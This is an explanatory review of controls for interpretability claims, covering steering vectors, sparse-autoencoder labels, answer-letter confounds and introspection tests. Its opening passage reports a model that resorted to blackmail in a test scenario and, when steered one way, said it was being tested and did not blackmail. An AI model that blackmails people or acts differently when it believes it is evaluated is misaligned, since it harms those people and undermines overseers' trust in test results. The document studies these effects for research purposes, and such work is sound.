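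Other experiments suggest that the choice of unrelated sentences can matter a great deal. A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith) reports that a control vector built from sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf, it said that it was being tested and did not blackmail anyone. Smith's article is an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, so its details may be unreliable.

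The shelf vector's effect reverses with its sign, which general damage wouldn't do, so the vector presumably overlaps with something that matters in the scenario. If the team had used only this control, it might have concluded that the evaluation vector did nothing special, and if it had used only a control with no effect, it might have attributed the entire effect to evaluation awareness. Testing vectors from many unrelated sentence pairs would show how often an arbitrary contrast changes the blackmail rate that much.

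Anthropic again steered against awareness of tests and graders in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the analysis of internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) instead relies on a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. This method doesn't require choosing a comparison for a steering vector, but describing an activation does not show that it influenced the model's behaviour.

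## Does a steering vector control the concept it is named after?

Researchers name a steering vector after the difference they meant the example pairs to show. But averaging over the pairs keeps every difference the pairs share, including unintended ones, such as the "No" at the start of every positive answer in Luo and colleagues' sycophancy data.

A vector that picks up such a difference can beat every random direction and still have the wrong name. Suppose the positive prompts ask for Kantian reasoning and the negative prompts simply ask for a decision. The two kinds of prompt differ in whether they ask for a moral theory at all, and also in which theory they ask for, so

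v = (asking for a moral theory) + (asking for Kant in particular)

A random direction contains almost nothing of either part. If the first part alone makes answers sound more principled, the vector will raise a score for Kantian reasoning far more than a random direction does. A vector built from requests for utilitarian reasoning might raise that score just as much.

### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

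Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, made this comparison in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. For each theory, the researchers gave the model moral dilemmas with an instruction defining the theory, then subtracted its activations under a neutral instruction. A judge model scored every steered answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

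In their competing-target test, the control for the Kantian vector is the utilitarian vector. If Y_K(v) is the Kantian score under vector v, and Y_U(v) the utilitarian score, then

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

specificity = ½ [Spec(K) + Spec(U)]

The subtractions cancel any effect that the two vectors share. Averaging Spec(K) and Spec(U) also keeps a vector that is only stronger from looking specific to its concept. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.10 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.04, Spec(K) would be 0.06 and look like a small success, but Spec(U) would be −0.06, so the average would be zero.

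A specificity that doesn't differ significantly from zero could just mean the experiment was too small, so Xu and Sun used an equivalence test, which requires choosing in advance the smallest difference that would matter. They chose 1/12, or half a point on the judge's six-point scale, and checked whether the 95% upper bound on specificity fell below it. As a positive control, they asked for each theory in the prompt, which should raise that theory's score and lower the other's.

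The table gives the results for one type of vector at the highest strength in the main experiment. The margin of 1/12 is 0.083.

| Model | Specificity of prompting | Specificity of steering | Upper bound for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. Asking for Kantian reasoning changed the scores to 1.00 for Kantian and 0.00 for utilitarian, while neither steering vector changed either score. Across all the dilemmas, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% of cases in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 33% in Qwen. Identical answers must have the same score whoever judges them. In Qwen, however,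 most of these answers were also identical to the unsteered answer.

That detail points to a weakness in the main experiment. The vectors were at most half as long as the average activation difference they came from, and they barely moved either score. Any two vectors with so little effect will look interchangeable. On the four dilemmas used for development, three vectors passed a usefulness test that included outperforming random directions. Their specificity was near zero. But none passed on new dilemmas, so the study has little direct evidence of a framework vector that is useful but unspecific.

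Xu and Sun also tried vectors at their full length and at twice that length. Specificity for the main pair was 0.02 to 0.03 at full length, and 0.05 to 0.06 at double length in Llama and Qwen. Because the test used only eight dilemmas, most of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out 1/12. In OLMo, specificity reached 0.14 at double length, but steering at that length also damaged the answers more than the researchers' limits allowed.

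The vectors themselves are very similar, which is evidence that does not depend on the judge. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s and a specific part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If the vectors for two ethical theories have equal length and cosine c, the part specific to each theory accounts for (1 − c)/2 of its vector's squared length. The cosines were 0.85 to 0.90, so 5–8% of each vector's squared length was specific to its theory. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as a vector for applying an unnamed ethical framework. It also had a cosine of about 0.7 with the part shared by two other vectors, one for giving an economic perspective and one for giving a legal perspective. Most of the Kantian vector would therefore be better named "answer from some stated perspective".

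Steering along the specific part alone helped when Xu and Sun scaled it up. Before the answers deteriorated too much, it recovered between a quarter and four-tenths of the separation that prompting achieved, compared with at most an eighth for a random direction.

The same method worked better for tone. The vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5. At double length, their specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin in all three models, so a steering vector can pass the test.

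The comparison in the table used only 32 new dilemmas, and everything else used eight. No human rated the answers. A second judge model gave the same verdicts, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first judge's (0.22 to 0.34). The large gap between prompting and steering is unlikely to depend on these details, but the exact specificity values might.

### Moving the answer letters

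When a steering vector is tested on multiple-choice questions, it may control the answer letter rather than the concept it is named after. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset of social situations. For example, cooking on a boat is labeled "expected" for the chef and "taboo" for the engineer.

The prompt listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The researchers built a vector from taboo towards expected by subtracting activations for situations like the engineer's from activations for situations like the chef's, all taken just before the model answered. At that point the model was about to write C for the chef's situations and A for the engineer's, so the vector may represent "more expected" or "more C and less A".

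Gao and colleagues separated these possibilities by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters. If A now stands for expected and C for normal, a vector for the meaning should favour A, while a vector for the letter should still favour C. The table shows the change in the log-likelihood difference between the target and source options, minus the change from random directions of the same length. The figures are averages over four models and the three possible pairs of labels.

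| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

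With the original letters, the vector beats random directions by 4.63 and appears to control the judgement of what is expected. In each of the other five versions, the letter effect is larger than the meaning effect.

We can also use the table to estimate roughly how much the letters and the meaning each contribute, if we assume that the total effect is the sum of a letter effect and a meaning effect. The letters' influence on the meaning column averages out over the three possible swaps of two labels, so the average of that column, (2.18 + 0.56 + 0.02)/3, or 0.9, is the meaning effect alone. By the same reasoning, the letter effect alone is 3.6. The predicted effect for the original version is their sum, 4.5, which is close to the measured 4.63. On this estimate, about four-fifths of the apparent success came from the letters.

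C was also always the third option on the page. Gao and colleagues therefore shuffled the rows and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, testing 108 versions. In every model, the effect depended more on a symbol's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) than on its row, although the effect was weaker with the new symbols. In three models, place in the sequence also mattered more than meaning, but in Qwen meaning had the larger effect.

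Most of the letter effect came from a small part of the vector. The researchers calculated which directions most strongly changed the model's preference among A, B and C, and kept between 4 and 16 of them, depending on the model. The part of the vector along these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest retained 1.0%. Removing the letter-sensitive part did not reveal a stronger effect on meaning, so that part had not been masking a powerful "expected" vector.

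### Why new questions do not help

The answer format makes this test circular, because the researcher builds and tests the vector on prompts in which C means "expected". Testing on new situations does not reveal the problem, because the confound is in the answer key. Comparing the vector with random directions does not reveal it either. The result can replicate perfectly on held-out data, like the brain-network findings that Rubinov criticised.

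The letter effect is not always larger than the meaning effect. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, OK or good, the meaning effect was larger on average for all five reassignments. That experiment also used different layers, a different strength and pairs of unrelated actions, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. On MNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, the letter effect was larger on average, though the meaning effect was again larger for Qwen.

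One remedy is to build the vector with all six letter assignments and average the results. In NormBank, this reduced the advantage of letters over meaning in every model and reversed it on average, from +0.58 to −0.96. The vector's apparent success with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while its effect on answers written out as words rose from 2.85 to 3.91. A researcher who looked only at the original format would have chosen the worse vector. (The +0.58 and −0.96 come from tests with the same six assignments used to build the vector, so they do not show how well it handles other formats.)

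Free-text tests don't use answer letters. Gao and colleagues reran the CAA vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2, and three judge models scored the free-text answers from 0 to 10. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards the refusing option but did not increase refusals in free text (−0.13). The sycophancy vector had no useful effect in multiple choice but raised free-text sycophancy by 1.11. Human ratings of 180 answers agreed closely with the judges' scores, so the difference between formats is probably not an artefact of the scoring.

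### A vector for correct answers that favours wrong ones

A vector's name can also fit its effect on some questions and not others. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built vectors by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones, then tested them in Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. The same vector favored whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

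Their explanation is that the vector represents the answer this model favours, which is often the correct one. In a related experiment with four models, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model assigned the higher probability. On new science questions, these probes picked the correct answer 70–83% of the time.

The steering result comes from a single model. Anything that made the model more confident in its existing preferences would produce the same pattern. Reporting results separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong would reveal this problem, which an average over mostly easy questions would hide.

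### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers have to name sparse autoencoder features after finding them, because the features do not come from example pairs. They usually base the name on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Such a label describes when the feature is active, but steering with the feature may have a different effect. Wu and colleagues' features, for instance, detected their concepts well but steered poorly.

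In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If a label based on those texts also described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. They asked the model questions about its identity and collected 96 answers at each steering strength.

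| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher about "the nature of thought". But much of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. The standard check for broken text, which looks for word loops and very short answers, flagged none of the 96.

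A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner text. Subtracting it reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of these answers passed the stricter check. The disclaimer label was accurate here but incomplete, because it didn't cover the switch to "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did run a permutation test on the step they used to find features, which compared activations on introspective answers with activations on practical ones, such as recipes. They shuffled the answers between groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference for any feature each time. The shuffled maxima averaged 1.43, while the real maximum was 31.55, which gives a p-value of 1/201. This is good evidence that some feature distinguishes the two kinds of text, but not that a label describes what a feature does under steering. The largest difference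 also belonged to a feature other than the disclaimer feature.

Steering with several features at once also had effects that were unexpected given the features' labels. When the researchers suppressed the disclaimer feature together with two others, labelled philosophy of mind and wonder, the model filled 4 of 12 recipes for tomato soup with meaningless codes while keeping the layout of a recipe. This happened in only 2 of 400 recipes with random directions that disturbed the activations about as much, and in none of 60 recipes with five other sets of three features.

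It is still unknown how often labels mislead. A search through 50 Qwen features for similar switches found one candidate, which the researchers rejected on inspection. Their rule for detecting switches would also have missed the disclaimer feature, and strong steering had degraded most of the text where a switch might have appeared.

### Injected concepts and introspection

A vector's name matters even more when a researcher asks the model about the vector. Lindsey introduced one such method, concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researcher adds a vector for a concept, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials and almost never reported a thought when none was injected.

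Trials without an injection can rule out that the model always says yes, but not that the injection makes it more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey also asked unrelated yes-or-no questions during injection. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that comparing how often the model says yes is too crude a test. Suppose a model prefers "No" by 10 logits when asked whether humans can breathe underwater, and by 2 when asked about an injected thought. An injection that adds 4 logits to "Yes" on both questions will change only the second answer.

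*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured the logits and got a negative result. In the small models it tested, the logits shifted towards "Yes" on questions with an obvious "No" answer, by enough to account for the entire shift on the introspection question.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found the opposite. Injection raised the probability of "Yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on introspection questions and by less than 0.2 points on questions with obvious answers, while random noise of the same length had almost no effect. The noise result is informative, but the obvious questions are a weak control when the effect is measured in probability. In the example above, the same 4-logit increase would raise the probability of "Yes" from 12% to 88% on the introspection question and by only a quarter of a percentage point on the obvious one. The probability sometimes shifted more on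 confusing questions than on introspection questions, which fits the argument in *Introspection or entropy?* that the size of the shift depends on how uncertain the model's answer was before injection.

Naming the concept is a harder test than saying yes, because a model with a general bias towards "Yes" would still have to produce the right word. The Claude models sometimes passed this test, but the open models tested in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) often detected a change and named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". These models may detect that something has changed without having access to what it was.

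There is also a question about what the researcher injected. Lindsey's recipe takes the activation just before the model replies to a request to talk about a word w, and subtracts the average activation for a contrast set X of 100 other words:

v(w, X) = a(w) − mean of a(x) over the words x in X

Replacing X with another contrast set X′ changes the vector by

v(w, X′) − v(w, X) = mean over X − mean over X′

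Changing the contrast set changes every concept's vector in the same way, whatever the word w is. If the contrast set consists mostly of concrete nouns, for example, the vectors for "justice" and every other abstract word will contain a general component for abstractness. A model could detect that component without detecting justice.

The problem is small if the contrast words are a random sample. Two random sets of 100 words would have averages that differ by about √(2/100), or 14%, of the typical distance between a word and the overall average. A larger sample reduces this difference, but it does not correct a list that favours one kind of word. Researchers can check for this bias by rebuilding each vector with several kinds of contrast set and seeing whether the model still names the same concept. They can also inject the difference between two contrast-set averages on its own. That vector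 stands for no particular word, so if the model reports an injected thought as often as before, its reports do not depend on the concept.

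## Which controls does each kind of claim need?

A control is useful only if it rules out an explanation that the claim has to exclude, so different claims need different controls. Suppose patching a head changes a model's answer. If the researcher claims only that the head affects the output, it doesn't matter that random damage to the head would have changed the answer too. But if the claim is that the head carries the city's name, random damage becomes the main rival explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* pairs each step of its argument with a control for that step's rival explanation.

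### Five claims and their controls

The table gives minimum controls for five common claims. The compute estimates assume 200 test prompts, free-text answers of 100 tokens and, unless the row gives another number, 99 draws for each random comparison. A forward pass is one run of the model, either to process a prompt or to generate one more token.

| Claim | Control | Rival explanation it removes | Forward passes |
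|---|---|---|---|
| This site affects the output | Repeat the patch on new prompts | The site came top of the search by luck | 600 |
| This site matters especially for this behaviour | Patch from five unrelated prompts | The patch only damages the run | 1,000 |
| | Remove random sets of components from the same layers | Any components there would do | 19,800 |
| | Remove the site during another task | The site matters for everything | 400 |
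| This circuit is the mechanism | Test random circuits of the same size | Any circuit that large would do | 19,800 |
| | Repeat the search on 100 fresh samples | The connections depend on the sample | 80,000 |
| | Repeat the search on 20 untrained networks | The method finds a circuit in any network | 20,000 |
| | Set single variables and predict the output | A different circuit fits equally well | 600 |
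| This direction represents the concept | Patch the whole activation at the same place | The direction activates a dormant pathway | 600 |
| | Test a vector for a competing concept | The vector carries something both concepts share | 800 |
| | Try all six assignments of three answer letters | The vector controls the letters | 2,400 |
| | Test three null families with matched KL | Any equally disruptive direction would do | 1.2 million or more |
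| This vector is a usable control | Compare free-text answers under steering, a plain instruction and neither | An instruction works as well, or steering works only on multiple choice | 60,000 |
| | Test cases where the behaviour should stay the same | The vector shifts every answer | 40,000 |

(The search costs assume attribution patching, which takes about as much computation as four forward passes per prompt.)

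Every claim also needs the new-prompts control in the top row. The first four claims get steadily stronger, but the last is a different kind of claim. Someone who only wants to control a model needs to know whether a plain instruction would be enough, but not what the vector represents.

Researchers searching for a circuit should patch in both directions, restoring activations and corrupting them. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an attention head and a neuron together complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring single activations reveals only the neuron, while corrupting them also reveals the head and the two input words. If researchers then test every connection separately, they need to correct for the number of tests, as Shi and colleagues point out.

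These controls rarely take enough compute to justify skipping them. The four circuit rows add up to about 120,000 passes, which take minutes on a modern GPU for a model as small as GPT-2 small. The null families for steering need the most compute.

### A plan for one steering claim

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a CAA vector makes a model correct users' false statements, and does so more than other directions that disturb the model equally. The following plan adapts Luo and colleagues' procedures.

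1. **Split the data.** Use 512 pairs to build the vector, 256 neutral prompts to set its strength and 512 items to test it, and keep a further set sealed for a replication. No factual claim should appear in more than one set. Balance the pairs so that the correct answer is equally often "Yes" and "No", and equally often first and second.
2. **Freeze the operating point.** Choose the layer where the pair differences agree best with one another, and the coefficient that gives a KL divergence of about 0.1 on the neutral prompts. Neither choice uses a behaviour score, so there is no search to correct for. The drawback is that another layer might have worked better.
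3. **Draw the controls.** Use isotropic directions, directions from the main activation subspace and label-shuffled directions, all matched on KL. Add a vector for contradicting the user whether or not the user is right.
4. **Run a positive control.** Put a vector for switching from English to French through the same procedure. Also test vectors that contain known amounts of the behaviour's gradient, to find the weakest alignment that the test can detect.
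5. **Write down what will count as failure,** then open the test set.

An experiment that uses three null families and Holm's method at 0.01, as Luo and colleagues' did, needs at least about 300 draws per family. With 320 draws per family, the vector passes only if no control matches its effect in two of the families and at most two controls do in the third. If the true rate of matching controls were 1 in 500 in every family, the vector would pass in only 52% of experiments with 320 draws, but in 92% with 999.

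Each direction takes 512 passes on the test items, plus 256 for each coefficient tried. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the coefficient, so one trial gives a good estimate of the right value, and three trials should usually be enough. That makes 1,280 passes per direction, or 1.2 million in total for 320 draws per family and 3.8 million for 999. Running 3.8 million passes should take less than a day on one data-centre GPU for a 14-billion-parameter model with 100-token prompts.

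A hypothesis also has to be specific enough for an experiment to refute it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) starts with the statement that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function. No experiment could refute this statement, because nobody has said what it would mean for it to be false. The paper's improved version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If that is true, removing such a direction should do more harm than removing single neurons.

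For the steering claim, the researcher could fix these conclusions in advance:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The French vector fails | None, because the test missed a known effect |
| The vector beats only the isotropic directions | It outperforms arbitrary directions, and the main claim fails |
| It loses only to shuffled directions, and the test also misses gradient vectors of similar alignment | Inconclusive |
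| It beats all three families, but the score drops by more than 0.10 when the user is right | It makes the model contradict users, and the main claim fails |
| It beats all three families and the contradiction vector, and the score holds up when the user is right | The claim passes for this model, layer and strength |

(The limit of 0.10 is the one that Luo and colleagues used.)

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds of this kind because they stop researchers from quietly restating a failed claim in a weaker form. It credits them with several of its findings, including that attribution patching ranked components almost in reverse near the end of training. Researchers who use thresholds can still make mistakes. The first version of Luo and colleagues' analysis code pooled cases where the user was right with cases where the user was wrong, contrary to their plan.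 They corrected the error after seeing the outputs, disclosed it and did not change the thresholds.

### Four proposals for reporting results

Researchers have made several proposals for how studies should report such claims. They overlap, but they would catch different errors.

Heimersheim and Nanda's advice is mostly about prompts, and they do not ask for a null distribution. For exploratory patching, they recommend clean and corrupted prompts that differ in one narrow respect, which shows what each component tracks. For confirmatory patching, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then corrupts all the components outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. They also judge a circuit's performance relative to its size, so recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with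 10%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which behaviour they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. It also asks them to report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is and whether other explanations fit equally well. The paper notes that 20 null draws are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, which is true for a single comparison. With three null families and Holm's method, 20 draws per family would give an adjusted p-value of at least 3/21, or about 0.14. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 59 draws per family.

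Lin and Liu borrow a convention from econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions that turn a measured association into a causal conclusion. They want a paper's abstract to say whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. The main text should number the assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each core one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

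- the circuit includes every relevant pathway;
- the patch activates no dormant pathway;
- the metric measures the property of interest.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) begin with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. They distinguish three levels of evidence. A probe that predicts refusals from an activation shows an association. Changing the activation and finding that the model refuses more or less often shows an effect of an intervention. A counterfactual is what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activation had been different. Their checklist covers whether the evidence is at the same level as the claim, which alternatives remain, what the researcher varied and where the result stops applying.

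These levels can be hard to assign. The checklist lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, but Joshi and colleagues counted "encodes" as counterfactual when they classified published claims. They also counted as counterfactual the claim that a component is necessary on a given prompt. Counterfactual evidence is usually hard to get. In medicine, for example, nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with the component removed. The researcher has to specify which other parts of the network may respond to the removal, since backup heads can hide its effect.

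The table compares how the proposals would deal with three errors, assuming that researchers follow them carefully.

| Proposal | A head that came top by luck | A "sycophancy" vector that only promotes "No" | One of two equally good circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Nanda | likely to catch it, by testing on broader prompts | only if the prompts vary the answer word | partly, by patching in both directions |
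| Dead Salmons | yes, through uncertainty estimates and nulls | not with random weights or shuffled labels | yes, by reporting both circuits |
| Lin and Liu | no rule about searches | yes, if the researcher questions the metric | yes, if the researcher tests for other pathways |
| Joshi and colleagues | partly, by varying prompts and seeds | yes, by testing other contrasts | yes, by listing alternatives |

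No single proposal covers all three errors reliably. The statistical controls work even when the researcher has not thought of the specific problem, but disclosure works only if someone has. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers publish claims in a machine-readable form so that software can recompute the scores, which would reduce the reliance on good faith.

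### Does exploratory work need controls?

One objection is that controls slow down exploratory research. The Dead Salmons paper largely accepts this and exempts work that generates hypotheses without testing them.

The exemption is reasonable as long as the result is treated as a hypothesis. It no longer applies when a paper reports the best head's effect size as a finding or builds its next experiment on that head. *What Would Falsify It?* adds that trying one estimator after another until one succeeds is also a search, even if each attempt looked like a separate test. Researchers doing exploratory work should therefore record how many things they tried, so that a later test can account for them.

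Some controls also take too little compute to be worth skipping. The sign-flipping test for the best head in a sweep uses effects already stored, so it needs no new forward passes. Checking the head on 200 new prompts takes 600 forward passes. Both take far less time than the weeks a researcher could spend explaining a head that ranked first by chance.

### Is usefulness evidence enough?

Another objection is that interpretability should be judged by results. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical tasks on which success would mean progress towards their real goal, and measure progress by how well they do on them. On this view, if a vector reduces sycophancy, it may not matter whether it represents sycophancy.

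The claim that a vector is a usable control doesn't have to meet Lin and Liu's rules, which apply only to papers that make causal claims. An engineer who reports that steering improved a score can therefore ignore them. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that different uses need different amounts of detail. Steering may require only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a single fact requires separating the individual variables within it.

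Even so, a claim of usefulness needs a comparison. The Dead Salmons paper points out that a practical benchmark without a null can still produce false discoveries. For instance, when Seth and colleagues retrained part of a model, the retraining was useful, but using a circuit to choose which weights to retrain worked no better on average than choosing them at random.

Joshi and colleagues' main reply is that success on one task supports a wider claim only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. They cite fact edits that revert when someone rephrases the question. A researcher can test rephrased questions without any theory of the mechanism, but nobody can test every situation in which people will use a model. Knowing why a vector works helps predict where it will stop working, which is the best argument for asking more than whether it is useful.

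### What does a failed test prove?

The opposite complaint about strict tests is that good interventions will fail them. Luo and colleagues required their vector to pass six tests, two against each of three null families. If a good vector had a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The real tests share data, which would probably raise this figure, but the chance of passing all six can't exceed the chance of passing the hardest one.

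Luo and colleagues concede this about their worst-item test, whose power they did not know. Drawing more controls would make the p-value more precise, but it would not solve this problem, because the test's power depends on the number of test items.

Their protocol therefore requires more evidence for a negative conclusion than for a positive one. To claim that a vector works, a researcher has to fix the operating point, set every coefficient without looking at the behaviour, show how the effect varies with the direction's alignment, and test each part of the claim separately. To claim that it does not work, the researcher also has to show how closely the controls resemble the vector and that the test would have detected an effect of known strength. It also helps to report each component's result, because readers learn far more from "beats random directions but not shuffled ones" than from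 "failed".

### When several mechanisms fit equally well

New samples reveal chance variation, and null models catch many cases where an experiment measures something other than what the claim is about. But when several explanations fit equally well, even unlimited data and perfect controls can't show which is right. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and the Dead Salmons paper describes it as the deepest problem in interpretability.

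Its example is the two-pathway network described earlier, in which A and B each copy the input and the output is 1 if either is on. As before, testing a circuit means setting every component outside it to 0, so intervening on those components doesn't change the circuit's prediction. If the input is 1 half the time, the circuits make the following share of wrong predictions:

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
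|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Standard faithfulness uses only the "no intervention" column, where three circuits score perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit removes "A and B", which is the correct answer, and leaves a tie between the other two. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two components alike must give both circuits the same score and cannot break the tie. With this evidence alone, the researcher should report that either pathway is enough.

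The other columns distinguish the circuits, because only "A and B" is right under every intervention. More generally, if at least one candidate is right under every intervention, adding interventions can only shrink the set of candidates that fit all the results. The objection is therefore correct that null controls can't distinguish between these circuits, but it would be wrong to extend it to all experiments.

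It is hard to know which interventions to try. This network has only two components to set, but in a large model two pathways may be interchangeable on some prompts and not on others. The Dead Salmons paper describes finding interventions that separate them as an open problem. Heimersheim and Nanda are more optimistic about backup heads, because these usually make up for only part of the main heads' contribution. They cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of it, which would leave a visible effect. In the name-completion task, though, the backup heads made up for almost the entire loss.

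## How often do published results survive these controls?

None of the studies discussed here repeated a random sample of published patching and steering experiments and applied the same set of controls to each, so they don't show what share of experiments in the field would still support their original claims. A sample of about 100 experiments would be enough to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points.

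They do offer three kinds of narrower evidence. Some researchers have re-run standard methods with controls added, one has repeated a single analysis in thousands of ways, and others have read published papers or run their code to check whether the claims are supported.

### Steering vectors on new questions

Raj re-ran CAA on the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had used, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. Raj built new vectors in four models and chose each layer by the behaviour score on validation questions. Raj then picked the coefficient that gave the largest gain at that layer while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The gain is the change, in the intended direction, in the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. Finally, Raj tested the chosen layer and coefficient, unchanged,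 on new questions.

The searches produced 109 different interventions. Their gains on the validation and test questions had a rank correlation of 0.945, and the average gain was 0.125 on validation and 0.124 on test. Choosing each operating point as the best of dozens therefore inflated the behavioural effects very little. These effects were large compared with the noise, like that of the 2-logit head in the earlier worked example.

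The limits on side effects held up less well. Raj counted an intervention as surviving if its gain on the test questions was clearly above zero and, on new benchmark questions, the 95% lower bound on each benchmark's change stayed within the budget. Each budget covers 56 searches, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions.

| Allowed loss | Searches that found a usable coefficient | Survived | Share of those found | Share of all 56 |
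|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 interventions kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget on the new benchmark questions. This is probably the winner's curse again, this time in the side effects instead of the target. The search favours the strongest coefficient within the budget, so it tends to pick one whose measured losses were small by chance.

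The 1-point test is also very strict. Suppose a vector does no net harm, but turns 1.5% of the benchmark answers from right to wrong and another 1.5% from wrong to right. With about 1,500 questions per benchmark, the lower bound lies about 0.9 points below the measured change. The vector would pass on all three benchmarks only about one time in five at the 1-point budget, but almost always at 3 points. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect this uncertainty. The 3-point test is a better guide, and about seven in ten interventions survived it.

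### The same vectors against three null families

Raj also compared every frozen intervention with 20 norm-matched random directions, 20 label-shuffled directions and 20 KL-matched random directions. The steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while each type of control averaged close to zero. The table shows how often a steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

| Model | Interventions | Norm-matched | KL-matched | Label-shuffled |
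|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 95.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 100% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| All | 109 | 96.3% | 84.4% | 72.5% |

With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values, so a useless vector would exceed it in roughly 5–10% of cases, not 2.5%. The observed pass rates are far higher, so luck cannot explain the overall result, though it could still explain some individual passes.

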